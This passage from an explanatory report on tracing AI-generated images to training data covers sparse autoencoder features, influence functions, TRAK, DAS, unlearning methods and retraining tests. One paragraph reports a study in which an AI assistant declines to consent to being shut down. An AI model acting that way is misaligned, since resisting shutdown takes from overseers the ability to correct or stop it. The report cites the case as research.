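The opposite result is also hard to interpret, because a model may have several routes to the same effect. The researchers tested this with prompts for things in unusual colours, such as a white stop sign. Without intervention, 62.9% of the pictures came out red. Suppressing the feature for red reduced this only to 43.8%, while also suppressing three features that link particular objects with red reduced it to 4.2%. Testing the first feature alone would have greatly understated the role of these associations. However,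 suppressing all four features destroyed the object in 13.8% of the pictures, including every picture of a blue strawberry. An artist's style could behave similarly if, for example, the model can produce it from either the artist's name or a typical subject.

Switching off one feature can also change which others are active. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) measured this in small language models, using sparse autoencoders that allow a fixed number of active features. Setting one feature to zero changed the list of active features in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. Many features fall just below the cutoff for being active, so a small disturbance can bring one in and push another out. Much of the change in the list therefore comes from the cutoff, not the language model. In a test on grammar, the newly active features accounted for only 8%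 of the intervention's effect on the model's output. The final picture or text is therefore better evidence of what an intervention did than a list of the features that changed.

### Whether the features are real

Li's results suggest that two analysts who examined the same model would often find different features, which makes attribution by features less credible. Li trained sparse autoencoders on the same layers of the same language model, changing only the autoencoders' random starting values. Only 20% of the feature directions in one run matched a single feature in another. Most of the rest corresponded to combinations of several features.

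If image models behave similarly, one expert might find a "Van Gogh" feature where another finds separate features for swirling skies, yellow and blue, and thick paint. Both sets may reconstruct the activations equally well, so neither expert would be wrong. The number of artists who "have their own feature", and any payment tied to that number, would then depend on who trained the autoencoder.

Feature names are also a weak point, since they usually come from looking at a handful of examples. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compared features from CLIP and DINOv2, which are image encoders and not generators, with labels that people had given to pictures of birds and everyday scenes. It allowed up to three features to stand for each label, since a concept such as "striped belly" may be split between a feature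 for stripes and one for bellies. Even so, the features matched the labels much less well than a simple classifier trained on the same embeddings to predict them, which shows that the autoencoder had not isolated information the embeddings contained. Failing to find a feature for an artist is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't learned the artist's style.

A feature may also match a label on ordinary pictures because it responds to something that often appears alongside the labelled attribute. Klotz and colleagues therefore made pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as the same bird with a plain and a spotted breast, and checked whether the matching features responded to the change. As one common type of autoencoder was made larger, its features matched the labels better and better, but their response to the actual change peaked early and then fell sharply. A feature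 named "Van Gogh" needs the same kind of test. It should respond when another painter's wheat field is redone in Van Gogh's style, but not to a wheat field that lacks that style.

Some of the usual scores for judging features wouldn't reveal these problems. Klotz and colleagues applied three of them to untrained autoencoders with random parameters. One score was nearly the same as for trained autoencoders on both collections, another differed little on the birds, and the third was better for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones.

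### From a style to the pictures that taught it

Suppose that a "Van Gogh" feature is active for his style whatever the subject, that other analysts find it too, and that setting it to zero removes the style from a picture. This would establish that the model represents the style and used it for that picture, but not which training images the model learned it from.

The feature may be active mainly because the user typed the name. When the prompt includes "in the style of Van Gogh", we learn little from an active Van Gogh feature that we couldn't have read in the prompt. In the watercolour example, suppressing the text-side features in the first two of four denoising steps removed the style, but suppressing them in the last two made no visible difference. Across 20 other features, the share of contributions that came from the text side fell from 90% in the first step to 5% in the last. The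 text encoder may also add its own associations, as CLIP may have done for Rutkowski. PixArt-α uses T5, a language model trained on text, so some of what its generator does with "Van Gogh" could come from written descriptions of his work.

Artists can also share features. If an artist's style breaks down as watercolour did, its parts will be things like haze and pastel colours, which thousands of painters and photographers have used, so none of them has a special claim to the pastel feature. The combination may be distinctive, but a model could assemble it from parts it learned from other people's work. A user might even get it by describing the parts to a model that has never seen the artist's pictures.

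Even a feature that only one style activates may have come from different sources. A generator that learned Van Gogh's style only from other people's imitations, as could happen with McKernan's, might develop nearly the same feature as one trained on photographs of his paintings, and the feature itself would not reveal which images were used. Mazur and colleagues trained their transcoders with prompts that people had written for Midjourney, without using any of FLUX's training images. Examining the resulting features alone could not identify a particular one of those images.

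The absence of a feature is also weak evidence that a model didn't learn from an artist's work. Zarei and colleagues took the 30 artists whose styles PixArt-α reproduced best and suppressed each style by further training only five of the model's 28 blocks. This worked about as well as retraining all the blocks. The altered model had still learned from all the original training pictures. A company could do the same before an inspection, and a search for the feature would find nothing.

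Some methods try to link features directly to training examples, but the leave-one-out test can also be applied to a feature. V, the measure of the model's behaviour, could be the strength of the style feature instead of the similarity of the whole picture. Retraining the model without particular works, or estimating the result, would then show which works were responsible for the feature's strength.

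## How do influence functions trace an output to training examples?

The leave-one-out test requires training a new model for each work removed. An influence function estimates the result from one trained model by calculating how its parameters would change if one training example counted slightly less. Frank Hampel developed the idea in robust statistics in 1974, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. Most current methods for tracing generated pictures to training images are versions of their formula or shortcuts for computing it.

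### The formula

Training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average error, or loss, over N examples:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σₙ ℓ(zₙ, θ)

If we reduce the weight of one example, zᵢ, by a small amount ε, training minimises L(θ) − ε · ℓ(zᵢ, θ). Setting ε to 1/N removes the example.

At a minimum the slope is zero, so the new best parameters θ(ε) satisfy

∇L(θ(ε)) − ε · ∇ℓ(zᵢ, θ(ε)) = 0

where ∇ stands for the gradient. Differentiating with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives

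H · dθ/dε = ∇ℓ(zᵢ), and therefore dθ/dε = H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(zᵢ)

H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of L. It describes the curvature of the loss, or how quickly the slope changes as the parameters move in each direction.

We want the effect on an output, so we choose a number m that describes the output, such as the model's loss on a generated picture. A small move in the parameters changes m by the gradient of m times the move. For full removal, this gives the influence function:

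change in m ≈ (1/N) · ∇m(output)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(zᵢ)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient of the loss on zᵢ gives the direction in which the parameters start to move when zᵢ is removed from training. The inverse Hessian determines how far they move. They move little where the loss curves steeply, because the other examples constrain them, and far where it is nearly flat. The gradient of m determines how much this movement affects the output. A training picture therefore gets a high score if the model relies on the same parameters to fit both it and the output, and if few other pictures constrain those parameters.

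### A worked example

A simple example is a model with one parameter, μ, which estimates the mean of some numbers. Its loss on a number x is ½(x − μ)², which has gradient μ − x and second derivative 1. For the data 1, 2, 3 and 10, the average loss is lowest at μ = 4.

How much would the estimate change if we removed 10? The gradient of the loss on 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. The Hessian is 1, and since the output is μ itself, the gradient of m is also 1. The formula gives

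¼ × 1 × 1 × (−6) = −1.5

The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the true change is −2. The formula has the right sign but underestimates the change by a quarter.

This happens because the formula is linear in ε, while the true response is not. Reducing the weight of 10 by ε changes the estimate by −6ε/(1 − ε). The formula keeps the −6ε but drops the denominator, which is ¾ when ε is ¼. Removing 10 also removes a quarter of the curvature, so the estimate moves further than the formula predicts.

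With N numbers, the predicted change is (μ − x)/N and the true change is (μ − x)/(N − 1). The prediction is 1 − 1/N of the true change, which is 75% for four numbers, 99% for a hundred and 99.9999% for a million. The formula ignores the curvature lost when a number is removed, but this matters less as the data grows because each number contributes a smaller share of the curvature.

Statisticians call this share the example's leverage, h. Dividing the prediction by 1 − h corrects the error, which here gives −1.5/0.75 = −2. In ordinary linear regression, the average leverage is the number of parameters divided by the number of examples, so the error shrinks with more data only if the number of parameters doesn't grow as fast. Stable Diffusion 1.4 had more than five times as many parameters as training images, so we can't assume its leverages are tiny just because the training set is large.

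### The assumptions that large networks break

The derivation assumes that training reached a unique minimum, that the Hessian can be inverted, and that the response to removing an example is close to linear. The estimate of a mean meets the last condition approximately and the others exactly.

Large networks violate all of these assumptions to some degree. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so the slope isn't zero. Many settings of the parameters fit the data about equally well, and retraining on the same data with a different random seed gives a different network. In some directions the loss is flat, so the Hessian can't be inverted, and in others it curves downwards, which reverses the sign of the predicted move. Researchers deal with flat directions through damping, which adds a small constant to the curvature in every direction. This makes the inversion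 possible, but the scores then depend partly on the constant.

The straight-line assumption also means that the formula estimates the effect of removing several works by adding up their separate effects. This leaves out the interactions between works that Murata and colleagues describe.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, accept that the formula does not closely match what happens when neural networks are retrained. They adopt a narrower interpretation, called the proximal Bregman response function, which describes what happens if we make the trained model fit one example slightly worse while keeping its parameters and other predictions close to what they were. This question concerns the existing model and has an answer even if training never reached a minimum. But an artist who asks what the model would have produced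 without her pictures is asking about a different training run. Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss changes that develop over a whole run, such as a major reorganisation of how the model represents its data.

### Making the curvature affordable

The Hessian has an entry for every pair of parameters. A small image generator with 35.7 million parameters has a Hessian with about 1.3 quadrillion entries, which would take up five petabytes. Even the gradients are hard to store, because each training example has its own gradient, with one number for every parameter.

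Most methods start by replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation that treats the network's predictions as a linear function of its parameters. This requires only first derivatives, and the curvature is never negative. But the matrix is as large as the Hessian, so these methods still have to make it smaller.

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, shrink the gradients. They multiply each gradient g, which has p numbers, by a random matrix P with p rows and only k columns:

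φ = Pᵀ g

A classic theorem by Johnson and Lindenstrauss guarantees that the inner products between the shortened gradients will, with high probability, be close to those between the originals. The influence formula consists of such products, so most of what it needs should survive. The score of training example i is then

score(i) = φ(output)ᵀ · (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ · φ(zᵢ) · qᵢ

where Φ contains the shortened gradients of all the training examples, and ΦᵀΦ takes the place of the Hessian. With k = 4,096, this matrix has about 17 million entries and is easy to invert. For a classifier, qᵢ is one minus the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, so an example that the model already gets right has little pull. The full derivation also divides by one minus the leverage, as in the example of the mean, but Park and colleagues found that this made little difference and left it out.

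TRAK also averages its scores over several models, each trained on a random subset of the data. Averaging reduces the effect of chance differences between training runs, which no training example is responsible for. It also helps with near-duplicates such as A and A′, each of which had a leave-one-out effect of zero because the other was still in the data. If each model is trained on a random half of the data, about half of the models will have seen exactly one of the two, and its contribution can be measured in those models. Finally, TRAK moves every score towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the smallest ones to zero, on the assumption that an output depends on only a few examples.

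However, if the random projection keeps too few dimensions, TRAK may fail to separate influential examples from irrelevant ones. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) compares a training example's influence on itself, which should be large, with its influence on an unrelated example, which should be close to zero. If the projection keeps k of the p original dimensions, the example's influence on itself can shrink in proportion to k/p, while the upper limit on its influence on the unrelated example shrinks only in proportion to √(k/p). Keeping one dimension in 10,000 could therefore make the influence on itself 10,000 times smaller but the upper limit only 100 times smaller.

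Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or K-FAC, keeps the gradients at full length and simplifies the curvature instead. It ignores interactions between parameters in different layers, which leaves one block of the matrix for each layer. Within a layer, the gradient for one example is the product of two short lists: the inputs a that the layer received, and the gradients b at its outputs. K-FAC averages the two separately:

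curvature of the layer ≈ average(a aᵀ) ⊗ average(b bᵀ)

The symbol ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million parameters, so its block has a trillion entries, but K-FAC stores only two matrices with a million entries each. Inverting these two is enough to invert the block. K-FAC assumes that a layer's inputs are unrelated to the gradients at its outputs, which is rarely exactly true. Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC, or EK-FAC, corrects part of the resulting error by keeping the directions that K-FAC finds and remeasuring the curvature along each one.

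Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC on language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The traditional approach solves for the inverse iteratively, possibly over thousands of steps that each take about as much compute as a gradient. EK-FAC was about as accurate and orders of magnitude faster. Computing gradients for the training texts then took the most compute, so the researchers calculated each gradient once and used it for dozens of queries. They could still search only a fraction of the training text, so they may have missed passages more influential than the ones they found.

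One query was a conversation in which an AI assistant is asked to consent to being shut down and declines. In an 810-million-parameter model, the most influential passages had little to do with the subject and mostly shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing". In the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage came from a novel in which the computer Hal pleads with a departing crew, and another influential passage described a man close to death in a desert. These passages share few words with the answer, so a search for exact matches, like the one in OLMoTrace, would not have connected them to it.

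### What to measure in a diffusion model

For a language model, the probability of a whole answer is easy to calculate and can serve as m. A diffusion model gives no such number for a picture. Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024), in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, consider several substitutes. The most common is the training loss, applied to the generated picture x as if it were a training image:

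ℓ(x, θ) = average over t and ε of ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

Here, ε is the added noise, no longer the small change in weight, and ε_θ is the network's prediction of that noise. A model usually has 1,000 noise levels, and each requires its own calculation, so researchers sample perhaps 10 or 100 of them. Even so, 100 noise levels and 50,000 training images require five million gradients.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues adapted K-FAC and EK-FAC to this loss. With K-FAC, almost any sufficiently small damping constant worked reasonably well, whereas TRAK's scores can become useless if the constant is too small. The only way to find a good constant for TRAK is to retrain the model many times and see which value best predicts the results, but attribution is supposed to avoid retraining.

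The choice of loss caused a more surprising problem. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, applied TRAK to diffusion models and tried replacing the loss in the gradients with other functions. They got better results from the squared size of the predicted noise:

‖ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

This method, D-TRAK, leaves out the true noise, so it no longer measures the model's error. The derivation does not justify this omission, and Zheng and colleagues say they have no satisfactory explanation for why the method works better.

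Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024) explain in *Diffusion Attribution Score* that a change in the loss compares each model with the true noise, when we want to know how the two models differ from each other. Suppose that the true noise at one pixel is 0.5. The full model predicts 0.8, and a model trained without picture i predicts 0.2. Both have a squared error of 0.09, so the loss does not show that removing the picture changed the prediction. D-TRAK's measure, the square of the prediction, falls from 0.64 to 0.04 and detects the change. But if the two predictions were 0.5 and −0.5, D-TRAK's measure would be 0.25 for both and would miss the change.

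Diffusion Attribution Score, or DAS, avoids both errors by comparing the predictions directly:

DAS(i) ≈ average of ‖ε_θ(x_t, t) − ε_θ₍₋ᵢ₎(x_t, t)‖²

where θ₍₋ᵢ₎ stands for the parameters without picture i. In the two cases above, this gives 0.36 and 1. Lin and colleagues don't train the second model. They estimate its parameters with the same kind of curvature calculation, and their derivation includes the division by one minus the leverage.

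They also tested the argument itself by generating 60 pictures, removing 1,000 random training images, retraining the model and generating the pictures again. How much a picture changed correlated at 0.257 with the change in loss and at 0.485 with the change in predicted noise. The change in predicted noise is clearly the better indicator, though it too leaves most of the variation unexplained.

Squaring the difference also means that a DAS score is never negative, so it can show that a training picture affected the model's predictions for an output, but not whether it made that output more or less likely. Someone who wants to credit the pictures that helped would need to know this.

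To save time, Lin and colleagues also tried calculating scores only for the 1,000 training images most similar to the output, as measured by CLIP, and giving all others a score of zero. This worked well in their tests, but it makes the method depend on resemblance again, so it would miss an image that influenced the output without looking like it.

### Unlearning the generated picture

Another way to estimate a training picture's effect is to make the trained model forget the picture and see how the output changes. Doing this for every training picture would take far too long. In *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024) instead make the model forget the generated picture, which they need to do only once per output. They then look for training pictures that the model now fits worse.

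Simply raising the loss on the generated picture would ruin the model, because it would forget much else at the same time. Wang and colleagues add a penalty for moving parameters that matter to the rest of the training data. The update is

θ_new = θ + (α/N) · F⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(output)

where α sets the size of the step and F, the Fisher information matrix, stands in for the curvature. In some cases, a single step is enough. They change only certain parameters in the layers that connect the prompt to the picture. The score of a training picture is then the increase in its loss:

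score(i) = ℓ(zᵢ, θ_new) − ℓ(zᵢ, θ)

For a small step, this increase is approximately

(α/N) · ∇ℓ(zᵢ)ᵀ · F⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(output)

This is the influence function with the training picture and the output swapped. Since F is symmetric, the swap doesn't change the result, so answering the reversed question also answers the original one. In practice, the method differs by measuring the loss on each training picture with the altered model instead of estimating it from a gradient. It needs no gradients for the training pictures and stores very little.

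But the method has to run the altered model on every training picture for each output. For a model trained on about 100,000 captioned photographs from the MS-COCO collection, that took 2.28 hours per generated picture, compared with 21.5 seconds to generate the picture. Image services typically charge 5 to 10 cents per picture, so attribution at this speed could cost far more than customers pay.

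In *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025) use the slow method to train a fast one. They generated 5,000 pictures and, for each, picked the 10,000 training images closest to it according to DINO, an image encoder. They ranked these images by influence, using an improved version of unlearning with EK-FAC curvature, which gave 50 million ranked pairs. They then trained a small network to adjust embeddings from DINO and CLIP's text encoder so that the most influential training images lie closest to the output. Attribution then becomes an ordinary embedding search in which distance represents estimated influence rather than resemblance.

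A search takes 18.7 milliseconds, which is about 2,500 times faster than D-TRAK and 400,000 times faster than unlearning. The researchers also built a version for Stable Diffusion 1.4, with candidates from 400 million LAION images. Retraining that model was impractical, so they checked only that the fast search reproduced the rankings from unlearning. These rankings depended heavily on the captions, and embeddings of the pictures alone predicted them poorly.

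The fast search learns to rank training images by influence, but not to estimate how much influence each one had. It could return similar-looking lists for an output that depends almost entirely on one photograph and an output that depends slightly on each of thousands. Errors in the unlearning method also carry over into the search results.

### Score discrepancy

In September 2026, Liu and colleagues combined several of these ideas in a method they call TID. The "score" in their paper's title is the quantity that tells a diffusion model which way to move a noisy picture so that it becomes more realistic. In a model that predicts noise, it is the predicted noise multiplied by a factor that depends on the noise level. TID therefore asks the same question as DAS, namely how much the model's predictions around an output would change without a training picture. But the definition also covers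 newer kinds of diffusion model that don't predict noise. The estimate is

TID(i) ≈ average over noise of ( g(output)ᵀ · G⁻¹ · g(zᵢ) )²

where g is the gradient of the model's summed output and G is the curvature, approximated with K-FAC.

Liu and colleagues repeated their removal tests on CIFAR-10, changing one part of the method at a time. Taking the gradient of the loss instead of the model's output reduced the result by about 9%. Adding different random noise to the output and the training picture reduced it by about the same amount, since the gradients then differ partly because of the noise. Restoring the leverage correction changed the result by less than 1%. That correction fixed the example of the mean, but TID uses scores only to rank pictures, and a correction that is similar for most pictures barely changes their order.

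TID still has to calculate gradients for the whole training set each time someone submits a batch of outputs, because storing them would take about a petabyte even for CIFAR-10. The second network, TIDE, removes this step. It adds up the activations from the generator's 12 blocks and condenses them into an embedding of 768 numbers. It learns from batches of training pictures, and TID ranks the pictures in each batch by their influence on one another. TIDE's training includes no generated pictures, but when the researchers tested it on some, its rankings had correlations of 0.86 to 0.89 with TID's.

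Activations alone don't reveal which training pictures a feature came from. TIDE can suggest candidates because it learned from gradients which activations are associated with shared influence, and because it compares the output with an embedding of every training picture. The learned associations and the embeddings both depend on the model and training set, so a developer who releases a new model has to train TIDE again.

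### Cost, storage and access

The figures below are for models trained on MS-COCO. The times and storage for TRAK, D-TRAK, unlearning and its fast version come from Wang and colleagues' 2025 study. The other figures come from Liu and colleagues, who used a different model and a faster processor.

| Method | Time per generated picture | Storage | Access needed for each query |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 3.76 minutes | 290 GB | Parameters, usually of several models or checkpoints; stored gradients |
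| D-TRAK | 46.7 seconds | 30 GB | Parameters; stored gradients |
| DAS | Under a second, after 38.1 hours of preparation | 7.8 GB | Parameters; stored gradients |
| Unlearning | 2.28 hours | 0.4 GB | Parameters; all training images |
| Fast search trained on unlearning | 18.7 milliseconds | 0.4 GB | Stored embeddings |
| TID | A new pass through the training set, after 6.4 hours of preparation | 2.5 GB | Parameters; all training images |
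| TIDE | Milliseconds, after 10 hours of preparation | 0.4 GB | Parameters; stored embeddings |

D-TRAK and DAS do nearly the same work for each query, so most of the difference between their times probably comes from how the two teams ran them. Storage is a more useful comparison. The MS-COCO images used in the 2025 study take up 19 GB, less than the gradients that D-TRAK stores for them. The fast methods need less than half a gigabyte, but they require preparation beforehand. These figures don't measure how well each method predicts the effect of retraining, and the method that uses the least time and storage isn't necessarily the least accurate.

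All of these methods need both the model's parameters and its training images at some stage, even if a later query needs only stored embeddings. Both are public for Stable Diffusion 1.4, but most commercial generators keep them private, so an artist can't run the calculation without the company's cooperation. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* describes a method that works without the model. It cuts the output and the training images into small patches, adds noise to the output, and weights each training patch by how closely it matches. The weights come from the formula for an ideal denoiser trained only on these images. An outsider could use the method on a closed model, but would still need the training images, and the scores would describe the ideal denoiser rather than the company's network.

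## How accurate are influence estimates when models are retrained to check them?

The most direct check on an influence estimate is the leave-one-out test, but removing one work usually makes too small a difference to measure. Two training runs on the same data also give different models, because they start from different random parameters and use the examples in a different order. With a large training set, these random differences can change the model far more than removing one work does.

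Averaging over more runs reduces the random error slowly, in proportion to the square root of the number of runs. If one picture's effect is a hundredth of the typical difference between runs, it takes about 10,000 runs to make the error as small as the effect. Researchers therefore test influence estimates in ways that produce larger effects, such as training models on random parts of the data, deleting hundreds or thousands of works at once, or adding a source themselves and checking whether the method finds it.

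### Predicting models trained on random subsets

The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, measures how well a method's scores predict the behaviour of models trained on different parts of the data. To calculate it, researchers draw M random subsets of the training data, all the same size, and train a model on each. They measure something about each model, usually its loss on one generated picture. Then they predict these measurements by adding up the scores of the works in each subset:

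prediction(S) = Σ score(i), over all works i in subset S

LDS = rank correlation between the M predictions and the M measurements

The rank correlation is 100% if the predictions put the models in exactly the right order and 0% if the two orders are unrelated.

Suppose a method gives four training pictures, W, X, Y and Z, scores of 4, 2, 1 and 0 for their contribution to an output. Adding these scores gives a prediction of 6 for a model trained on W and X, 5 for W and Y, 3 for X and Y, and 1 for Y and Z. If the trained models' actual fits to the output are 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.2, the method has ranked the middle two models in the wrong order, and the rank correlation is 80%.

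Chance differences between training runs affect these measurements too. Zheng and colleagues therefore train three models with different random seeds on every subset and average the results. Lin and colleagues had only one model per subset for two of their image collections and warn that this may have made the results less accurate.

LDS has the advantage of testing all the scores at once, including the low ones. It can also detect the effects of near-duplicates such as A and A′, because it uses random subsets, as TRAK's averaging does. But adding up scores assumes that works don't interact. Wang and colleagues chose not to use LDS for their unlearning method because neither unlearning nor embedding search gives scores that add up this way.

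Another weakness is that these tests usually measure the loss, which Lin and colleagues found to be a poor guide to visible changes in the picture. A method with a high LDS therefore predicts the loss well but may predict changes in the picture less well.

The table gives the LDS that Lin and colleagues measured for generated pictures. CIFAR-2 contains two of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the ArtBench sets, which contain art in two or five styles.

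| Training set | Images | CLIP similarity | TRAK | D-TRAK | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 5,000 | 4.0% | 15.9% | 25.7% | 30.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1.7% | 10.3% | 16.1% | 23.7% |
| ArtBench-2 | 5,000 | 8.7% | 20.0% | 26.5% | 32.3% |
| ArtBench-5 | 12,500 | 6.6% | 19.5% | 23.9% | 32.8% |

All three gradient methods clearly did better than CLIP, which compares the pictures without using the model. But even the best correlation, 32.8%, is low. Its square is about 0.11, so the predictions account for roughly a tenth of the variation in the retrained models' rankings. Some of the remaining variation is training noise, which no method could predict.

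The scores were also lower for generated pictures than for real pictures kept out of training. On CIFAR-10, DAS scored 33.2% for real pictures and 23.7% for generated ones. This gap matters because the pictures people want to trace when they attribute AI outputs are generated. Lin and colleagues suspect that the quality of the generated pictures affects attribution, but haven't tested this.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues report that their method, K-FAC influence, beat earlier methods both on LDS and when they retrained without the most influential images.

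### Why unjustified choices scored better

TRAK uses a gradient, in theory that of the quantity one wants to predict. Zheng and colleagues measured LDS by the training loss, so the gradient of the loss should have done best. They compared it with several alternatives on CIFAR-2, using 1,000 noise levels.

| Quantity whose gradient the method uses | LDS for generated pictures |
|---|---|
| Training loss (TRAK) | 15.5% |
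| Loss weighted to give a proper bound on the log-probability | 5.8% |
| Squared size of the predicted noise (D-TRAK) | 23.9% |
| Plain average of the predicted noise | 21.5% |

The version with the strongest theoretical justification scored lowest. The gradient of the average predicted noise predicted the loss better than the loss's own gradient did, even though that average measures neither the model's error nor the probability of the picture. With only 10 noise levels, the squared size of the predicted noise still scored 16.2%, slightly more than the loss scored with 1,000. Zheng and colleagues found similar advantages on CIFAR-10, on photographs of celebrities and on a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on art, so the result was not limited to one small collection.

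This is probably partly because, as Lin and colleagues say, the loss doesn't compare the models with each other. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested variants of TID. Using the squared output, as D-TRAK does, reduced their result by only 2.5%, while using the loss reduced it by about 9%. Using K-FAC influence's method of estimating the curvature reduced it by 5.1%. The choice of what to differentiate therefore mattered more than the choice of curvature, which had received much of the theoretical attention.

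An improvement to one method may not help another. When Wang and colleagues applied D-TRAK's change to the loss in their unlearning method, they saw no comparable gain. We also can't trust a score just because it was derived from the influence formula. The reason to trust D-TRAK is that its predictions held up when researchers retrained small models. That evidence is indirect for a model that nobody has retrained, such as a commercial generator.

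### Deleting the highest-scoring images

In a deletion test, researchers remove the works that a method scored highest for an output, retrain the model, and compare the effect with that of removing the same number at random. This test comes closer than LDS to what people mean when they call some works responsible for an output.

Wang and colleagues ran a large test of this kind on a model trained on 118,287 captioned photographs from MS-COCO. They generated 110 pictures with it. For each picture and each method, they trained new models from scratch without the 500, 1,000 or 4,000 training images that the method ranked highest, making 330 new models per method. They measured how much worse each new model fitted the original picture, and how similar the new model's picture from the same prompt and seed was to the original.

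The results below include two methods from Wang and colleagues' 2025 study. One is a later version of unlearning that uses EK-FAC curvature, and the other is the fast search trained to imitate it. Loss is in thousandths. CLIP measures similarity, and a lower value means the picture changed more.

| Method that chose the images | Rise in loss, 500 removed | Rise in loss, 4,000 removed | Similarity, 500 removed | Similarity, 4,000 removed |
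|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 3.51 | 3.47 | 0.786 | 0.785 |
| DINO embedding search | 4.76 | 8.06 | 0.741 | 0.627 |
| TRAK | 5.18 | 7.05 | 0.765 | 0.749 |
| D-TRAK | 5.44 | 9.59 | 0.731 | 0.644 |
| Unlearning | 5.57 | 9.78 | 0.735 | 0.636 |
| Unlearning with EK-FAC | 5.83 | 10.70 | 0.715 | 0.580 |
| Fast search | 5.28 | 9.35 | 0.737 | 0.605 |

The random row shows why we learn so little from single removals. The loss rose by about 3.5 whether the researchers removed 500 random images or 4,000. This rise must come almost entirely from retraining, since the original model fits its own output better than another model does. To see the effect of removing the chosen images, we have to subtract about 3.5 from the other rows.

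All the methods in the table found images that mattered more than random ones. But at 4,000 images, DINO, which uses no information about the generator, did better than TRAK. TRAK's choices also doubled the rise in loss while hardly changing the regenerated picture, which again suggests that the loss poorly predicts what a viewer would see. The best method also depends on the measure. By pixel difference, D-TRAK's choices changed the pictures slightly more than those of unlearning with EK-FAC.

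Liu and colleagues used a design that needs less computation because one retrained model can test many outputs. For each picture in a fixed set of generated pictures, they scored the training images and took the top 2%. They deleted all of these images together, retrained the model and regenerated every picture. They summarised the results with AUC, which is the probability that a picture changes more after a targeted deletion than after a random deletion of the same size. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The figures are averages over four ways of comparing pictures and six runs.

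| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP embedding search | 0.613 | 0.590 | 0.704 |
| DINO embedding search | 0.631 | 0.567 | 0.731 |
| D-TRAK | 0.671 | 0.720 | 0.711 |
| DAS | 0.762 | 0.804 | 0.733 |
| Mirrored unlearning | 0.870 | 0.850 | 0.738 |
| TID | 0.835 | 0.889 | 0.783 |
| TIDE | 0.858 | 0.850 | 0.748 |

Mirrored unlearning is the 2026 method from *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew*. It also makes the model forget the generated picture.

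The results for art are encouraging for methods that use the model. On ArtBench-10, embedding search did little better than chance, while TID reached 0.889. On the photographs in MS-COCO, their advantage nearly disappeared. DINO, DAS and mirrored unlearning scored within 0.007 of each other, with standard errors between 0.02 and 0.03. When Liu and colleagues used CLIP alone to compare the pictures, DINO scored higher than TID, at 0.811 against 0.788. CLIP responds mainly to subject matter, so it may favour searches that remove images of the same subject.

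Deleting one combined set also doesn't show whether each list was right for its own output, because an output may change when training images chosen for a different output are removed.

Even when a separate set of images is deleted for each output, the test evaluates the set as a whole, not each image in it. If 500 of the 4,000 deleted images caused the entire effect, the method would still pass, and the other 3,500 would be counted as influential even though they had no effect. A method can also appear to fail when it rightly lists image A but misses its near-duplicate A′, because a model retrained without A can still produce the picture. A deletion test also cannot rule out that another set of the same size would have had a larger effect.

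### Adding a known source

The AbC (Attribution by Customization) benchmark avoids retraining from scratch by adding chosen examples to a finished model. In their 2023 study, Wang, Efros and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion further on an exemplar, which was either one photograph of an object or, typically, seven to twelve works in one style. This took about six minutes per model. They then generated new pictures of the object or in the style, mixed the exemplar with a million random images from LAION, and tested whether a search using the generated picture would find the exemplar.

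The researchers made more than 18,000 such models and over four million images. They measured the share of exemplar images that appeared among the top ten results. Random guessing would find about one in 100,000. Without extra training, general-purpose encoders found 19% to 55% of the object exemplars but only 17% to 23% of the style exemplars. ALADIN, an encoder designed to describe style, did worse on styles than CLIP and DINO. Further training on the benchmark's examples improved the encoders, including on artists and objects they hadn't seen.

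Wang and colleagues tested unlearning in 2024 on a smaller version of the benchmark, with 20 models, 400 generated pictures and 100,000 LAION images. It matched the specially trained encoders on objects and clearly beat them on artists' styles. The encoders sometimes returned pictures of the same subject when the exemplar had supplied the style. D-TRAK came second on styles but did worse on objects. Its weaker results may mean its approximations are less accurate for a model as large as Stable Diffusion.

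The benchmark is useful because the researchers know one real cause of each output, even in a model too large to retrain. But images from the original training also shape the output, and the benchmark counts them as wrong answers. For example, one of the test models learned from paintings by Alfred Sisley. If Stable Diffusion had already learned Sisley's style from other reproductions, a method that found those reproductions would score lower, even though its answer was reasonable.

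The exemplar also has far more influence than an ordinary training image, because the model is trained on it repeatedly at the end of training. To test whether this matters, Wang and colleagues trained the model further on 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 unrelated photographs. Encoders that did well on the benchmark were usually good at finding these photographs too, but the relationship weakened at 1,000. Training on hundreds of millions of images is even less like the benchmark's conditions.

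### Music

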